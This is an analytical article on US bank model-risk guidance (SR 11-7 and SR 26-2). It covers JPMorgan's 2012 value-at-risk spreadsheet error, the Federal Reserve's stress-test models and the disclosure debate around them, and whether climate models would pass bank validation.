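SR 26-2 states that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". SR 11-7 made a similar point about independence in 2011, but still treated the separation of validators from developers and users as the default. The new guidance calls only for "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", along with expertise and the standing to get a model changed. A bank could meet that standard with a small team inside the modelling department, if the team's criticism led to changes. But without the default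 of separation, an outsider will find it harder to tell such a team from one that approves whatever its colleagues build.

Other changes bear more directly on models with long horizons or disputed theory.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the theory | Published research and sound industry practice, generally | No mention of published research; evaluating theory "may be important for some models" |
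| Long forecast horizons | Back-test over the full horizon, with early-warning measures in the meantime | No specific advice |
| Faults too severe to fix | Reject the model | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "may be warranted" |
| Outside suppliers | Obtain evidence of how the supplier built and tested the model; plan for losing the supplier | Understand the model and monitor it; no mention of contingency plans |
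| Board of directors | Ultimately responsible; it or its delegates review policies every year | No specific duties |

The agencies now suggest that, for some models, comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory. They have also dropped their earlier warning against taking too much comfort when two models agree. A bank could therefore support one damage function by showing that it resembles another, even if both were fitted to much the same data. A validator who objected could no longer cite a passage against this, though the 2026 text does not recommend it.

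The agencies also count testing during a model's development as a form of outcomes analysis. In 2011 they said that such testing, even on data held back from the fitting, was no substitute for a back-test. Under the new text, a bank's validators might therefore give more weight to a climate modeller's hindcast, although the statistical reason for caution about hindcasts is unchanged.

The withdrawn guidance, SR 11-7, is more useful than SR 26-2 as a standard for climate models because it describes tests that a model can fail and what a bank should do when one does. Under SR 26-2, it is much harder to say what failing validation would mean.

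### Legal force

SR 11-7 was never binding law, but lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell point out that its reference to "supervisory expectations" left banks unsure how examiners would treat a departure from it. The new guidance settles this by stating that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisory criticism is the step short of formal enforcement, in which examiners tell a bank's management that a problem needs fixing.

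The agencies limit the promise in a footnote, where they state that they may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's letter to banks, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), makes the same distinction by adding the word "alone" to the statement that non-compliance will not bring criticism.

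An examiner cannot criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, for example by leaving its mortgage model unchecked for six years. If the model has understated losses so badly that the bank's reserves are inadequate, the examiner can act, because inadequate reserves endanger the bank regardless of the guidance. If the neglect has not yet harmed the bank, the examiner would have to argue that the neglect is itself unsafe, which is harder than pointing to a missed review.

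The disclaimer changed less than its wording suggests. Since 2021 the agencies' regulations, which the footnote cites, have barred examiners from criticising a bank simply for not complying with guidance. Other policies also affect what examiners can do in practice. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for supervisory criticism generally.

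### Two definitions of a model

The agencies changed the definition of a model in several places.

| Element | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of method | Quantitative | Quantitative and "complex" |
| What it applies | "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" | "statistical, economic, or financial theories" |
| What it produces | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative estimates |
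| Stated exclusions | None in the definition itself | Simple arithmetic; rule-based processes and software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |

A damage function fits both definitions, since it applies economic theory and statistics to produce a number. The one possible difficulty is the word "complex", because applying the function can take only simple arithmetic, which the 2026 text excludes. If the function is 0.3% of output times the square of the warming, the loss at 3°C is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7% of output. Choosing the 0.3 and the square takes statistics and economic theory, and a bank that treated the formula as simple arithmetic would be ignoring those choices, which are the part most likely to be wrong.

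A purely physical climate model solves equations for the movement of air, water and heat, usually by dividing the planet into cells and calculating how each changes over a short time step. Solving equations numerically is a mathematical technique, so the 2011 definition clearly covers the model. None of the theories named in the 2026 guidance describes it well. The exclusion may also apply, if a bank regards the simulation as software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

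The definition could still cover climate models, because they are not purely physical and modellers often use statistics to tune them. The emulators that stand in for full climate models are even closer to statistical models, because their builders fit them to the full models' results. The agencies also write that the guidance "may be useful for any type of model", so a bank could apply it to a climate model even if the definition does not cover it.

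This is an interpretation of the wording, and the agencies have not ruled on climate models. The guidance doesn't explain why the agencies dropped the word "mathematical", and nothing suggests they had atmospheric physics in mind. Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers think the narrower definition was probably meant to reduce the number of systems covered and to reassure banks unsure about particular tools.

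The change may have little practical effect on banks, because the validators of their credit models would still have to consider the quality of any climate data those models use. It matters more to the claim that a climate model would fail bank validation, because a critic would first have to show that the 2026 guidance covers the model.

The agencies also narrowed the definition of model risk from "adverse consequences" to "adverse financial consequences". The older wording applies more naturally to governments. If a ministry sets a carbon tax too high or too low because of a faulty model, much of the harm may be to people's health or to ecosystems and won't appear in any bank's accounts.

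### Britain and Canada

American banks with foreign subsidiaries may face stricter expectations abroad. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since 17 May 2024 to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its definition of a model includes mathematical theories, as the 2011 American definition did, and also covers non-numerical outputs. The authority expects banks to validate models independently and make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. It also asks them to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that influence important decisions, even if they are not models. The American agencies now exclude such methods if they are not based on statistical, economic or financial theory.

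Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final revised Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. The previous version covered deposit-taking institutions, and the new one also covers insurers. It defines a model by its use of theoretical, empirical or judgemental assumptions or statistical techniques. The definition does not limit the theory to any field, and it expressly includes artificial intelligence.

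A physical climate model would fit either country's definition more easily than the new American one. All three countries scale the work to how material a risk each model poses. The larger differences are the American promise not to criticise non-compliance and the narrower range of methods the American text covers.

### Reactions and later developments

In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) urged the federal government to clarify how model risk guidance applied to artificial intelligence and to make it more "risk-based and innovation-centric". When the new guidance appeared, Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, thanked the agencies for "necessary, practical and actionable updates", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026). He said the old guidance had created uncertainty and held back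 innovation. Both groups represent banks, which pay for compliance, so their approval is evidence that the burden has fallen, but not that models will be as well tested as before.

Much of the criticism concerned a footnote that excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that produce content or act with some autonomy) from the guidance because they are changing so quickly. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that banks would have to work out the risks of these systems for themselves. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, September 2026) reported that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies. The looser rules for validating ordinary models drew less attention. A more favourable American Banker article, *Regulatory silence on generative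 AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that SR 11-7 was meant to fight the risk of using bad models, while SR 26-2 also recognises the risk of not using models.

In April the agencies said they would soon ask the public for information about model risk management in general and AI in particular. They had not yet done so in July, when the consultancy Charles River Associates published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of "super intelligence", its new term for artificial intelligence. The framework creates no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, and the OCC confirmed in a footnote that the April principles still apply to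 other AI models.

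## JPMorgan's 2012 value-at-risk model: bank validation that failed

JPMorgan Chase required a separate Model Review Group to approve new models, broadly in line with SR 11-7. In January 2012, less than ten months after the guidance was issued, the group approved a value-at-risk (VaR) model that roughly halved the reported risk of the office using it. A portfolio of credit derivatives in that office later lost about $6.2 billion.

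Two reports from 2013 give the fullest accounts. The bank's management task force published one in January, and the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the other, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, in March. Most of what is known about the model's inner workings comes from the task force's report. The bank had some interest in blaming a faulty spreadsheet rather than its trading strategy, but the report also harshly criticized the bank's own reviewers.

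### A breached limit and a new model

The losses arose in the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Bruno Iksil, a trader in London, built positions so large that they moved market prices, and other traders called him the London Whale.

JPMorgan limited risk with a 95% VaR, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in twenty. In January 2012, according to the Senate subcommittee, trades by the Chief Investment Office (CIO) pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million for four days in a row. Senior managers temporarily raised the limit to $140 million. The request they approved stated that a new model for the CIO was almost ready and would cut the office's VaR by 44%, to $57 million.

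The bank began using the new model at the end of January, and the breach ended. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2013) notes that JPMorgan kept the VaR limits it had set under the old model, so the CIO could continue adding risk without exceeding them. Suppose the old model puts a portfolio's VaR at $100 million, exactly at its limit, and the new model puts it at $50 million. The traders can now double every position before they reach the limit again. Even if the new model was more accurate, the bank needed to reconsider the limit when it changed models, because managers had chosen that limit based on the old model's numbers.

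Between January and the end of March the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion, and the Chief Investment Office (CIO) reported losses of about $700 million. On 13 April the bank told investors that the CIO's average VaR for the quarter had been $67 million. On 10 May it announced that it had gone back to the old model, which put the average at $129 million.

In January 2013, the OCC put the final loss at more than $6 billion, and the Senate subcommittee put it at $6.2 billion or more. New Statesman's *Is Excel the most dangerous piece of software in the world?* gives up to $9 billion, which is too high. JPMorgan could absorb the loss, since its *Third Consecutive Year of Record Net Income* reports a profit of $21.3 billion for 2012.

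### Dividing by the sum

To estimate how much the portfolio might lose in a day, the new model needed to know how much hazard rates had moved in the past. A hazard rate is the rate at which a company is expected to default, inferred here from the price of insuring its debt. The developer meant to measure each move as a relative change, by taking the difference between the new rate and the old one and dividing it by their average:

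change = (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

The spreadsheet divided by the sum instead:

change = (new − old) / (new + old)

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the second formula always gives half the result of the first. The table shows both formulas applied to an invented hazard rate over five days.

| Day | Hazard rate | Change, divided by average | Change, divided by sum |
|---|---|---|---|
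| 1 | 2.00% | | |
| 2 | 2.20% | +9.5% | +4.8% |
| 3 | 2.10% | −4.7% | −2.3% |
| 4 | 2.30% | +9.1% | +4.5% |
| 5 | 2.15% | −6.7% | −3.4% |
| Standard deviation | | 8.7% | 4.4% |

The standard deviation, the usual measure of volatility, also falls by half. If changes are normally distributed with a mean of zero, hazard rates should rise by more than 1.645 standard deviations on one day in twenty. For a portfolio that loses $8 million each time they rise by 1%, the correct formula gives a VaR of about $115 million (1.645 × 8.7 × $8 million), while the faulty one gives about $57 million. If the limit were $100 million, the error would make a portfolio in breach appear to be well within it.

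A mistake of this kind is easy to miss on a chart, because every move keeps its direction and its size relative to the others. Checking a single cell by hand would have revealed it. A rise from 2.0% to 2.2% is an increase of about a tenth, but the spreadsheet would have returned less than a twentieth.

The task force thought the error had probably halved the measured volatility, but could not determine how much it had lowered the VaR. It did not know whether the error affected every instrument, and changes in the correlation estimates would have offset part of the effect. So the fall in reported risk may also have had other causes, including deliberate features of the new model.

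### How the model got through review

According to the task force, the trader who asked for the new model believed the old one overstated the portfolio's risk, and the new model's developer reported to that trader. SR 11-7 had warned that people who use a model tend to question only the results that hurt them. The trader's complaint about the old model led to its replacement, and nobody on the trading side had a reason to complain about the new one.

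CIO staff pressed the Model Review Group to finish quickly. The task force found some evidence that this pressure led the group to speed up its review, and thought it might have made the group more willing to overlook operational problems. The reviewers were formally independent because they did not work for the CIO, but the CIO's own risk managers were in a weaker position. According to CFO magazine, the task force found that some of them did not feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices, that the office's risk committee met infrequently, and that the office's new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders were building the positions.

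The review group also asked for only limited back-testing and did not analyse the results closely enough. This was a serious omission because back-testing is good at catching errors of this size. If daily results follow a normal distribution and a bank reports half the true 95% VaR, losses will exceed the reported figure on about 20% of days instead of 5%. Over a quarter of 60 trading days, the bank would see about twelve exceptions instead of the expected three. Reviewers could have used back-testing to detect that something was wrong with the model, though not to identify the faulty cell.

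JPMorgan could have suspected a problem with the new model without a back-test. The old model provided a benchmark, and its value-at-risk estimate for the same positions was about twice as high. Under SR 11-7, the bank was supposed to explain such a gap. JPMorgan's managers knew that the new model was expected to lower value-at-risk before they approved the higher limit, and they treated the reduction as a solution to the limit breach.

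The calculations ran through a chain of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied and pasted data from one to the next. In *The Importance of Excel*, the law professor Kwak (2013) drew attention to this little-noticed part of the task force's report. He argued that spreadsheets are fragile because they keep no audit trail, so someone can type over a number without anyone else finding out. The model's developer had never built a VaR model before. He also ran the model once it was in use, and formulas and code changed often, with too few controls. JPMorgan could not have met SR 11-7's standard for process verification with spreadsheets that kept no record of changes.

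The Model Review Group described the manual process as error-prone but approved the model with an action plan under which the CIO would automate the calculation. The task force concluded that the group had no basis for thinking the CIO could do this on the planned timetable. Neither the group nor the CIO's risk staff checked whether the calculation had been automated, and it never was. Because nobody enforced the plan, it was not the kind of compensating control that SR 11-7 called for.

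The task force could not establish when the formula error entered the spreadsheets. If it was there before approval, the reviewers could have found it by recalculating a few results. If someone introduced it afterwards, the January review could not have caught it, because a validation covers only the model as it stands at the time. Only controls on later changes or monitoring of the model's results could have caught it then.

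### What better validation could have prevented

The spreadsheet explains at most part of the loss, because a correct VaR would not have made the trades profitable. It would have shown managers that the CIO was taking more risk than they had authorised, but they might still have let it continue, as they had already responded to one breach by raising the limit. The CIO also breached limits on measures other than VaR. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of its various risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012.

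Another JPMorgan model, used for the comprehensive risk measure that new capital rules required banks to calculate, gave a much more alarming result. In late February, it estimated that the credit portfolio should lose more than $6.3 billion in only one year in a thousand. The CIO's chief market risk officer wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The portfolio's eventual loss was very close to $6.3 billion, but this is partly coincidence, since the measure describes an extreme case and does not forecast what will happen.

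A daily measure can be compared with a yearly one only after a rough conversion. A 95% daily VaR of $67 million implies a daily standard deviation of about $41 million. If days are independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation over 250 days is √250 times as large, or about $640 million, and the loss exceeded in one year in a thousand is 3.09 times that, or about $2 billion. Starting from a VaR of $129 million gives just under $4 billion. The remaining gap might have had an innocent explanation, such as the risk of sudden large losses from defaults, which ordinary daily moves don't reflect. Still, a reviewer who did this calculation would have had reason to ask why one of the bank's models implied three times as much risk as another.

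Supervisors also missed the warning. The Senate subcommittee found that JPMorgan had disclosed the breaches and the new model's effect on VaR in routine reports to the OCC, which did not follow up at the time.

### The regulators' orders

In January 2013 the OCC ordered JPMorgan's main bank to correct its controls, and the bank consented without admitting or denying the findings. The OCC based the order on unsafe or unsound practices and on violations of its capital rule for trading risk. The enforceable order also required the bank to write a plan to ensure compliance with Bulletin 2011-12, the OCC's version of SR 11-7, although the bulletin was nonbinding guidance and the OCC did not treat departure from it as a violation in itself.

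Several of the order's terms correspond closely to what had gone wrong:

- Reviewers had to have explicit authority to challenge developers, and the bank had to prevent "undue reliance on the model developer's input".
- A material change of method required a documented update or an independent review, in enough detail for someone to audit the change.
- Models that needed manual work, including spreadsheets, had to have safeguards before the bank put them into use, and the bank had to examine those controls again afterwards.
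- At least once a year, the bank had to look for models that did not conform and correct them promptly.

The Federal Reserve (2013) issued a parallel order against the parent company, criticising the people who were supposed to supervise the validators. American Banker's *Are Regulatory Orders Against JPMorgan Just a Slap on the Wrist* quotes the order's finding of deficiencies in the "model governance function's oversight of the model validation processes" for the CIO. JPMorgan Chase said in a securities filing that many of the required changes matched what its own task force and a board committee had recommended.

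Michael Cavanagh, the executive who led the task force, admitted that calculation mistakes had lowered the VaR. According to IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings*, he said the bank had since strengthened the Model Review Group and reviewed all its VaR models for market risk. Better Markets' *JPMorgan switches risk model again after whale loss* reports that by early 2013 the bank was using at least its fourth VaR model for the credit portfolio since January 2012. The bank said the latest change had an "insignificant impact" on average VaR. Frequent changes make a model harder to judge, even if each one is an improvement, because a new model has no track record.

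An order today to comply with SR 26-2 would give a bank far less specific instructions.

### Does validation make bank models better?

JPMorgan's case shows that a bank with a formal validation process can approve a bad model, but we can't infer from one case how often that happens. Investigators studied this model because it was involved in a $6.2 billion loss, and spreadsheet errors that reviewers catch in time don't lead to Senate reports.

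Studies of many banks give a better idea of how accurate VaR models are, but they don't show what validation contributes. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002), in *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, examined six large American banks and found that their VaR estimates were generally too high, yet predicted risk no better than a simple statistical model of the banks' daily profits and losses. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, found that Canadian banks overstated risk even more. Over 7,354 trading days, losses exceeded the banks' 1% VaR twice, when about 74 exceptions would have been normal. Supervisors are less likely to punish errors in this cautious direction. Both studies cover years before SR 11-7.

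Banks can also have an incentive to report too low a VaR. *Strategic under reporting of bank risk*, by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, describes a trade-off in the capital rules. A bank that under-reports its VaR needs less capital today and is penalized only if markets later move enough to produce exceptions, by which time it may be able to raise capital on better terms. The paper finds that when a bank's equity falls, its losses exceed its reported VaR more often in the following quarter. Honest mistakes would have no obvious reason to follow that pattern, which suggests that banks' internal checks did not fully remove the incentive to under-report. The finding does not show whether banks with stronger validators under-reported less.

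None of these studies isolates the effect of validation. Researchers would need to compare similar models that had received strict and lax reviews, or the same models before and after review. Banks and supervisors keep most validation reports confidential, and a rejected model never builds up the record that would show whether validators were right to reject it. The riskiest models also tend to get strict reviews, so a simple comparison could make validation look harmful even if it helped.

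The case for bank validation therefore rests more on reasoning and individual failures than on measured results. The reasoning is good, since a hand check would have exposed the error in JPMorgan's formula and a proper back-test could have exposed the understated risk. But a bank's approval is weak evidence that a model is sound unless the bank can also produce the tests. Critics who say that climate models would fail bank validation should compare them with the tests described in SR 11-7, because the models that banks approved did not always pass those tests either.

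## The Federal Reserve's stress-test models: projections that depend on a scenario

Validators can compare a value-at-risk model's forecasts with about 250 outcomes a year. Finance also relies on models whose results can rarely be compared with actual outcomes, and the best known are the Federal Reserve's stress-test models. Every year the Federal Reserve designs a hypothetical severe recession, estimates how much the largest American banks would lose in it, and uses the results to help set the capital each bank must hold. Like a projection of warming under assumed emissions, these estimates hold only if the scenario occurs.

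Congress required the stress tests in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. They cover banks with at least $100 billion in assets, 32 of them in 2026.

### From a recession to a capital requirement

In the Federal Reserve's 2026 stress-test scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, the economy shrinks by 4.6%, house prices fall 30% and share prices fall 58% (Sweet, 2026, *All 32 of the nation's biggest banks clear the Fed's annual*). The Federal Reserve sets a quarterly path for each variable, and its models project each bank's income and losses over nine quarters. The banks supply detailed data on their loans and securities.

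For many loans, the models project losses the way an ordinary credit model does. Suppose a bank holds $100 billion of mortgages. In a normal year, 1% of them default and the bank loses 20% of each defaulted loan, or $0.2 billion. In the scenario, higher unemployment raises defaults to 5% and lower house prices raise the loss on each defaulted loan to 40%, so the bank loses $2 billion, ten times as much. Other models estimate revenue, running costs and falls in the value of securities. Banks with large trading operations also face a sudden shock to market prices.

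The Federal Reserve adds all this up to get the bank's capital ratio, which is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets (a total in which riskier assets count for more). A bank with $60 billion of capital and $500 billion of risk-weighted assets starts at 12%. If it earns $25 billion before losses and loses $40 billion, its capital falls to $45 billion and its ratio to 9%, ignoring taxes. The bank's "stress capital buffer" is then

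buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + one year's planned dividends

with dividends also measured as a share of risk-weighted assets, and with a minimum of 2.5%. If dividends come to 0.5%, the buffer is 3.5%. The bank must add that to the basic requirement of 4.5%, so it needs a ratio of at least 8%, and more if it is one of the very largest banks.

In the 2026 stress test, the 32 banks' projected losses totaled $708 billion, and their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8% to 11.2%. All of them passed. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that this was the smallest fall since the Federal Reserve reformed the test in 2020. The banks may have become safer, or the models may have understated their losses, but nobody can tell from the result alone. A lot of money depends on that result. Shortly after the announcement, JPMorgan raised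 its dividend and said it would buy back another $50 billion of its own shares.

### Testing a projection when its scenario does not happen

Suppose a model puts annual losses on credit cards at 0.8 times the unemployment rate. In a scenario with 10% unemployment, it projects losses of 8%. The recession never comes, unemployment stays at 4.5%, and the bank loses 4.2%. The model seems to have been far too pessimistic. But if validators feed in the actual unemployment rate, the model gives only 3.6%, so it was too optimistic. The gap between outcome and projection has two parts:

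outcome − projection = (result with actual inputs − projection) + (outcome − result with actual inputs)

−3.8 = −4.4 + 0.6

Only the 0.6 is the model's error. The −4.4 arises because the economy did not follow the scenario. For a fair comparison, validators also need data on the bank's actual loans, since the bank may have stopped lending to risky customers.

This check can be run every year, but it mostly tests the model in ordinary conditions. Another model might set losses at 0.178 times the square of the unemployment rate. At 4.5% unemployment both models project losses of 3.6%, but at 10% the first projects 8% and the second almost 18%. Climate damage functions have the same problem at high levels of warming.

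Past recessions provide some of the missing evidence. Developers can leave 2007–09 out of the data, fit the model to the remaining years, and see whether it predicts the crisis losses when given the actual fall in house prices. But few recessions are available. American unemployment has reached 10% only three times since the Second World War, in 1982, 2009 and 2020, and detailed loan records cover at most the last two. Local slumps help, because unemployment can double in one state while barely moving in another, but they do not reproduce a national panic in which every bank tries to sell the same securities.

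The 2020 recession showed how a model can err by omitting a variable. That June, the Federal Reserve ran its models on three pandemic scenarios, in which unemployment peaked at between 15.6% and 19.5%, and projected loan losses of $560 billion to $700 billion at 34 banks. Unemployment had already reached almost 15% in April, but the banks' loan losses were far smaller than projected, partly because unemployment fell quickly. Congress also sent money to households, and lenders let many borrowers postpone payments. A model fitted to earlier recessions would have predicted that many of those borrowers would default. Whether that is a fault in the model depends on whether the next recession brings similar help, and no statistical test can establish that.

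An older American stress test failed much more seriously. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used it to set the two mortgage companies' capital requirements until the government took control of them in 2008. Frame, Gerardi and Willen studied the part that projected losses on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015). They found that the assumed fall in house prices was too mild, and that the regulator never updated the model's equations while the capital rule was in force. Each fault made projected losses too low. A more severe scenario would have corrected only the house-price assumption, and running the model with actual house prices would have exposed only the outdated equations, so validators have to examine the scenario and the model separately.

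Validators can use benchmarking and sensitivity analysis without waiting for a recession. Large banks run their own models on the Federal Reserve's scenario, and both the banks and the Fed should be able to explain a big difference between their results. But banks have an interest in projecting small losses, so their figures are not a neutral benchmark. Validators can also raise peak unemployment in the scenario from 10% to 11% and see whether projected losses grow by a believable amount. These checks can reveal a model that gives absurd results, but a model can pass all of them and still be wrong about the size of the losses.

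### Who checks the Federal Reserve's models

SR 11-7 was addressed to banks, so it never applied to the Federal Reserve's own models, but the Federal Reserve set up similar controls. A validation group, separate from the staff who develop the models, reviews them. In 2012 the Board of Governors also created a Model Validation Council of outside academics to advise on how well it was assessing its models. The council could offer independent expertise, but it could not stop the Board from using a model.

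The Board's Inspector General reported on the validation work in October 2015. The problems included reliance on a few key people and changes to models late in the annual cycle. Late changes can make an earlier validation no longer apply, as may have happened with JPMorgan's spreadsheet. The Federal Reserve's own reviews had already identified some of the problems. Reviewers also needed to tell management more about what had limited their checks, and the Inspector General recommended a better model inventory.

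In November 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, made the more basic criticism that the Federal Reserve had applied its principles of model risk management to the individual models but not to the combined system that produces the capital ratios. The bank in the earlier example has projected earnings of $25 billion and projected losses of $40 billion. If typical errors in the two estimates are $5 billion and $8 billion, and they are independent, the typical error in the final figure is √(5² + 8²), or about $9.4 billion. That is 1.9% of the bank's risk-weighted assets, compared with a projected fall of three percentage points in its capital ratio. If one faulty assumption makes earnings too high and losses too low, the errors add up to $13 billion, or 2.6%. Validators could therefore consider each model acceptable even though the resulting capital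 requirement is much less certain than it looks.

Both reports describe the programme as it stood about a decade ago, but they show that the Federal Reserve found its own guidance, SR 11-7, hard to follow when it had to validate a large system of models with few recessions to test it on.

### The banks' lawsuit and the 2026 rules

For years the Federal Reserve described its models in general terms but withheld much of the detail. Large banks wanted to see the equations. According to Hintze (2026), so did some Federal Reserve governors, including Randal Quarles, its vice chair for supervision from 2017 to 2021.

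On 23 December 2024 the Board announced that it would seek public comment on major changes to its stress tests. Bank trade groups sued the next day, complaining that opaque models gave volatile and sometimes unjust results. They argued that federal law already required public comment on the models and scenarios, and the Financial Services Forum's *Fed Proposal Marks Progress in Improving Stress Test Transparency* repeats that argument. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* quotes the regret of Michelle Bowman, now the vice chair for supervision, that the Board acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

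In October 2025 the Federal Reserve Board published its stress-test models for comment. The documentation set out the models' equations, variables and assumptions, with the reasons for them. The Board's notice, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), also proposed inviting comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models.

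The Board ran the 2026 test before it had finished considering the responses. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) explains that the test mostly used the 2025 models. The Board froze the banks' existing buffers until 2027 to avoid basing new ones on models still under review. Under SR 11-7, this would have counted as a compensating control, because the Board kept running the test but restricted how it used the results.

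On 30 September 2026 the Board adopted the reforms by six votes to one. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the changes include annual comment on scenarios and models and the averaging of results over two years. Bao (鲍) gives the fullest details in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Averaging starts in 2028, so that both years' results will come from models that have been open to comment. Banks with large trading books will face two market shocks a year, and the one causing the larger loss will count. The Board expects the changes to cut the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level.

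Averaging alone could produce a reduction of that size. Each new average keeps one of the two old results, so it changes by half the difference between the new result and the one it replaces. If results are independent from year to year, the typical change is half as large as it would be without averaging. But steadier estimates are not necessarily more accurate, because if the models understate losses by a third every year, the average does too.

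In early December 2026 the trade groups decided to withdraw their lawsuit, according to *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大* (2026), a short report on 中财网, another Chinese financial news site. The groups said the Federal Reserve now disclosed the models' equations and coefficients before the test. If they withdrew the lawsuit, the court would not rule on their claim that the law required this disclosure.

### Outside challenge or a guide to passing

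The argument for disclosure follows from the idea of effective challenge, since people cannot find a mistake in an equation they cannot see. According to a Federal Reserve statement (2025), the Board's staff argued that openness would build confidence in the test's fairness and produce feedback the Board could use to improve its models. Banks know their own loans well and have good reason to read the documentation closely.

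Their reasons for doing so are one-sided, though, like those of the model users SR 11-7 warned about. If most of the detailed comments come from banks, the models could become more lenient over time even if the Board accepts only the good ones, because it would hear about overstated losses more often than understated ones. Academics and public-interest groups can comment too, but they have less data and far fewer staff.

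The other objection is that banks could game a published model. Such a model might assign a 2% loss to property loans worth less than 60% of the building's value, and a 6% loss to larger ones. By lending 59% instead of 61%, a bank could cut the projected loss on $1 billion of loans from $60 million to $20 million while hardly reducing its risk. Worse, it could choose the loans that pay the most interest among those the model treats as equally safe. These are often the riskiest, so the bank's real risk would rise while its capital requirement stayed the same.

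In a 2019 policy statement on stress testing, the Federal Reserve said it feared that full disclosure of its models would lead banks to concentrate in the same assets. Banks might also copy its models instead of developing their own, creating a "model monoculture" in which they would all miss the same risks. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the 2026 rules, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and with it the banks' resilience.

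Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, show mathematically that keeping a stress-test model secret deters banks from gaming the test but can also deter useful lending, because a bank that does not know how the test will treat a loan may decide not to make it. Whether secrecy is worthwhile depends on conditions such as how much the regulator knows about the bank. Glasserman and Tangirala, in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, found that the losses projected for each bank in one year closely resembled those in the next, so banks could learn a good deal from past results even though the models were secret.

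No one yet knows how much gaming the new rules will cause, because the Board published the full documentation only in October 2025. One way to find out would be to track whether banks shift towards loans whose risk the models understate, and whether those loans later default more often than projected. The Board would then need to be able to correct the models quickly. The mortgage regulator's experience is a warning, because its published model stayed the same while the market it described changed. An annual comment process gives the Board a regular opportunity to revise the models, although banks can also use it to oppose revisions.

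Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, wants the Federal Reserve to stop setting capital requirements with the test and instead use it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging the banks' own assumptions, Bao reports. Banks would then gain less from fitting their portfolios to the model, because it would no longer set their capital requirements. But they could also dispute the results more easily, and the public would have more trouble seeing what supervisors had done about them.

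## The Federal Reserve's climate exercise and the claim that its models would fail validation

In its 2023 climate exercise, the Federal Reserve had six large banks estimate how hurricanes, other disasters and a fast move away from fossil fuels would affect their loans. The exercise was exploratory and had no capital or supervisory consequences.

Two years earlier, Clifford Rossi had told a House subcommittee that the models behind climate scenarios would not pass the validation that regulators require of banks. Rossi teaches finance at the University of Maryland and previously spent 23 years in the industry, first as a regulator and then as a risk executive at firms including Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Citigroup.

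### Rossi's case against the models

In his testimony in *Addressing Climate as a Systemic Risk*, Rossi (2021) accepted that climate change is a real risk to banks. He objected to making banks run scenarios or restrict their lending based on models he considered unready.

He first pointed out that the Federal Reserve's stress tests cover nine quarters, while the NGFS scenarios run to 2100. Longer financial forecasts are less accurate, and a bank replaces most of its loans over decades. Citigroup had acknowledged in its 2020 climate report that the scenarios did not fit the time horizon of its lending. The models also work on a global scale, but a bank needs information about particular buildings and borrowers.

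Rossi then cited a graph of 299 climate model simulations from the IPCC's 2013 report. The simulations spread further apart over time, and observed temperatures ran near the low end. He concluded that the models could contain large errors and that prudent model risk management would not let banks base lending decisions on them. The graph leaves out every year since 2013, so it isn't enough to judge how good the models are. The spread also doesn't directly measure model error, because simulations can differ in their assumed emissions and random weather as well as their physics. SR 11-7 recommended ranges over single numbers, so openly reporting a wide range doesn't breach it.

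He also complained that climate scientists tend to average good and bad models together. Suppose five models project warming of 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 5.0°C. Their average is 2.84°C, or 2.3°C without the last model. Averaging improves the estimate if all five models are reasonable and their errors are independent, but a known fault in the last model would distort the average. A validator would therefore want to see the individual results and the reasons for including each model.

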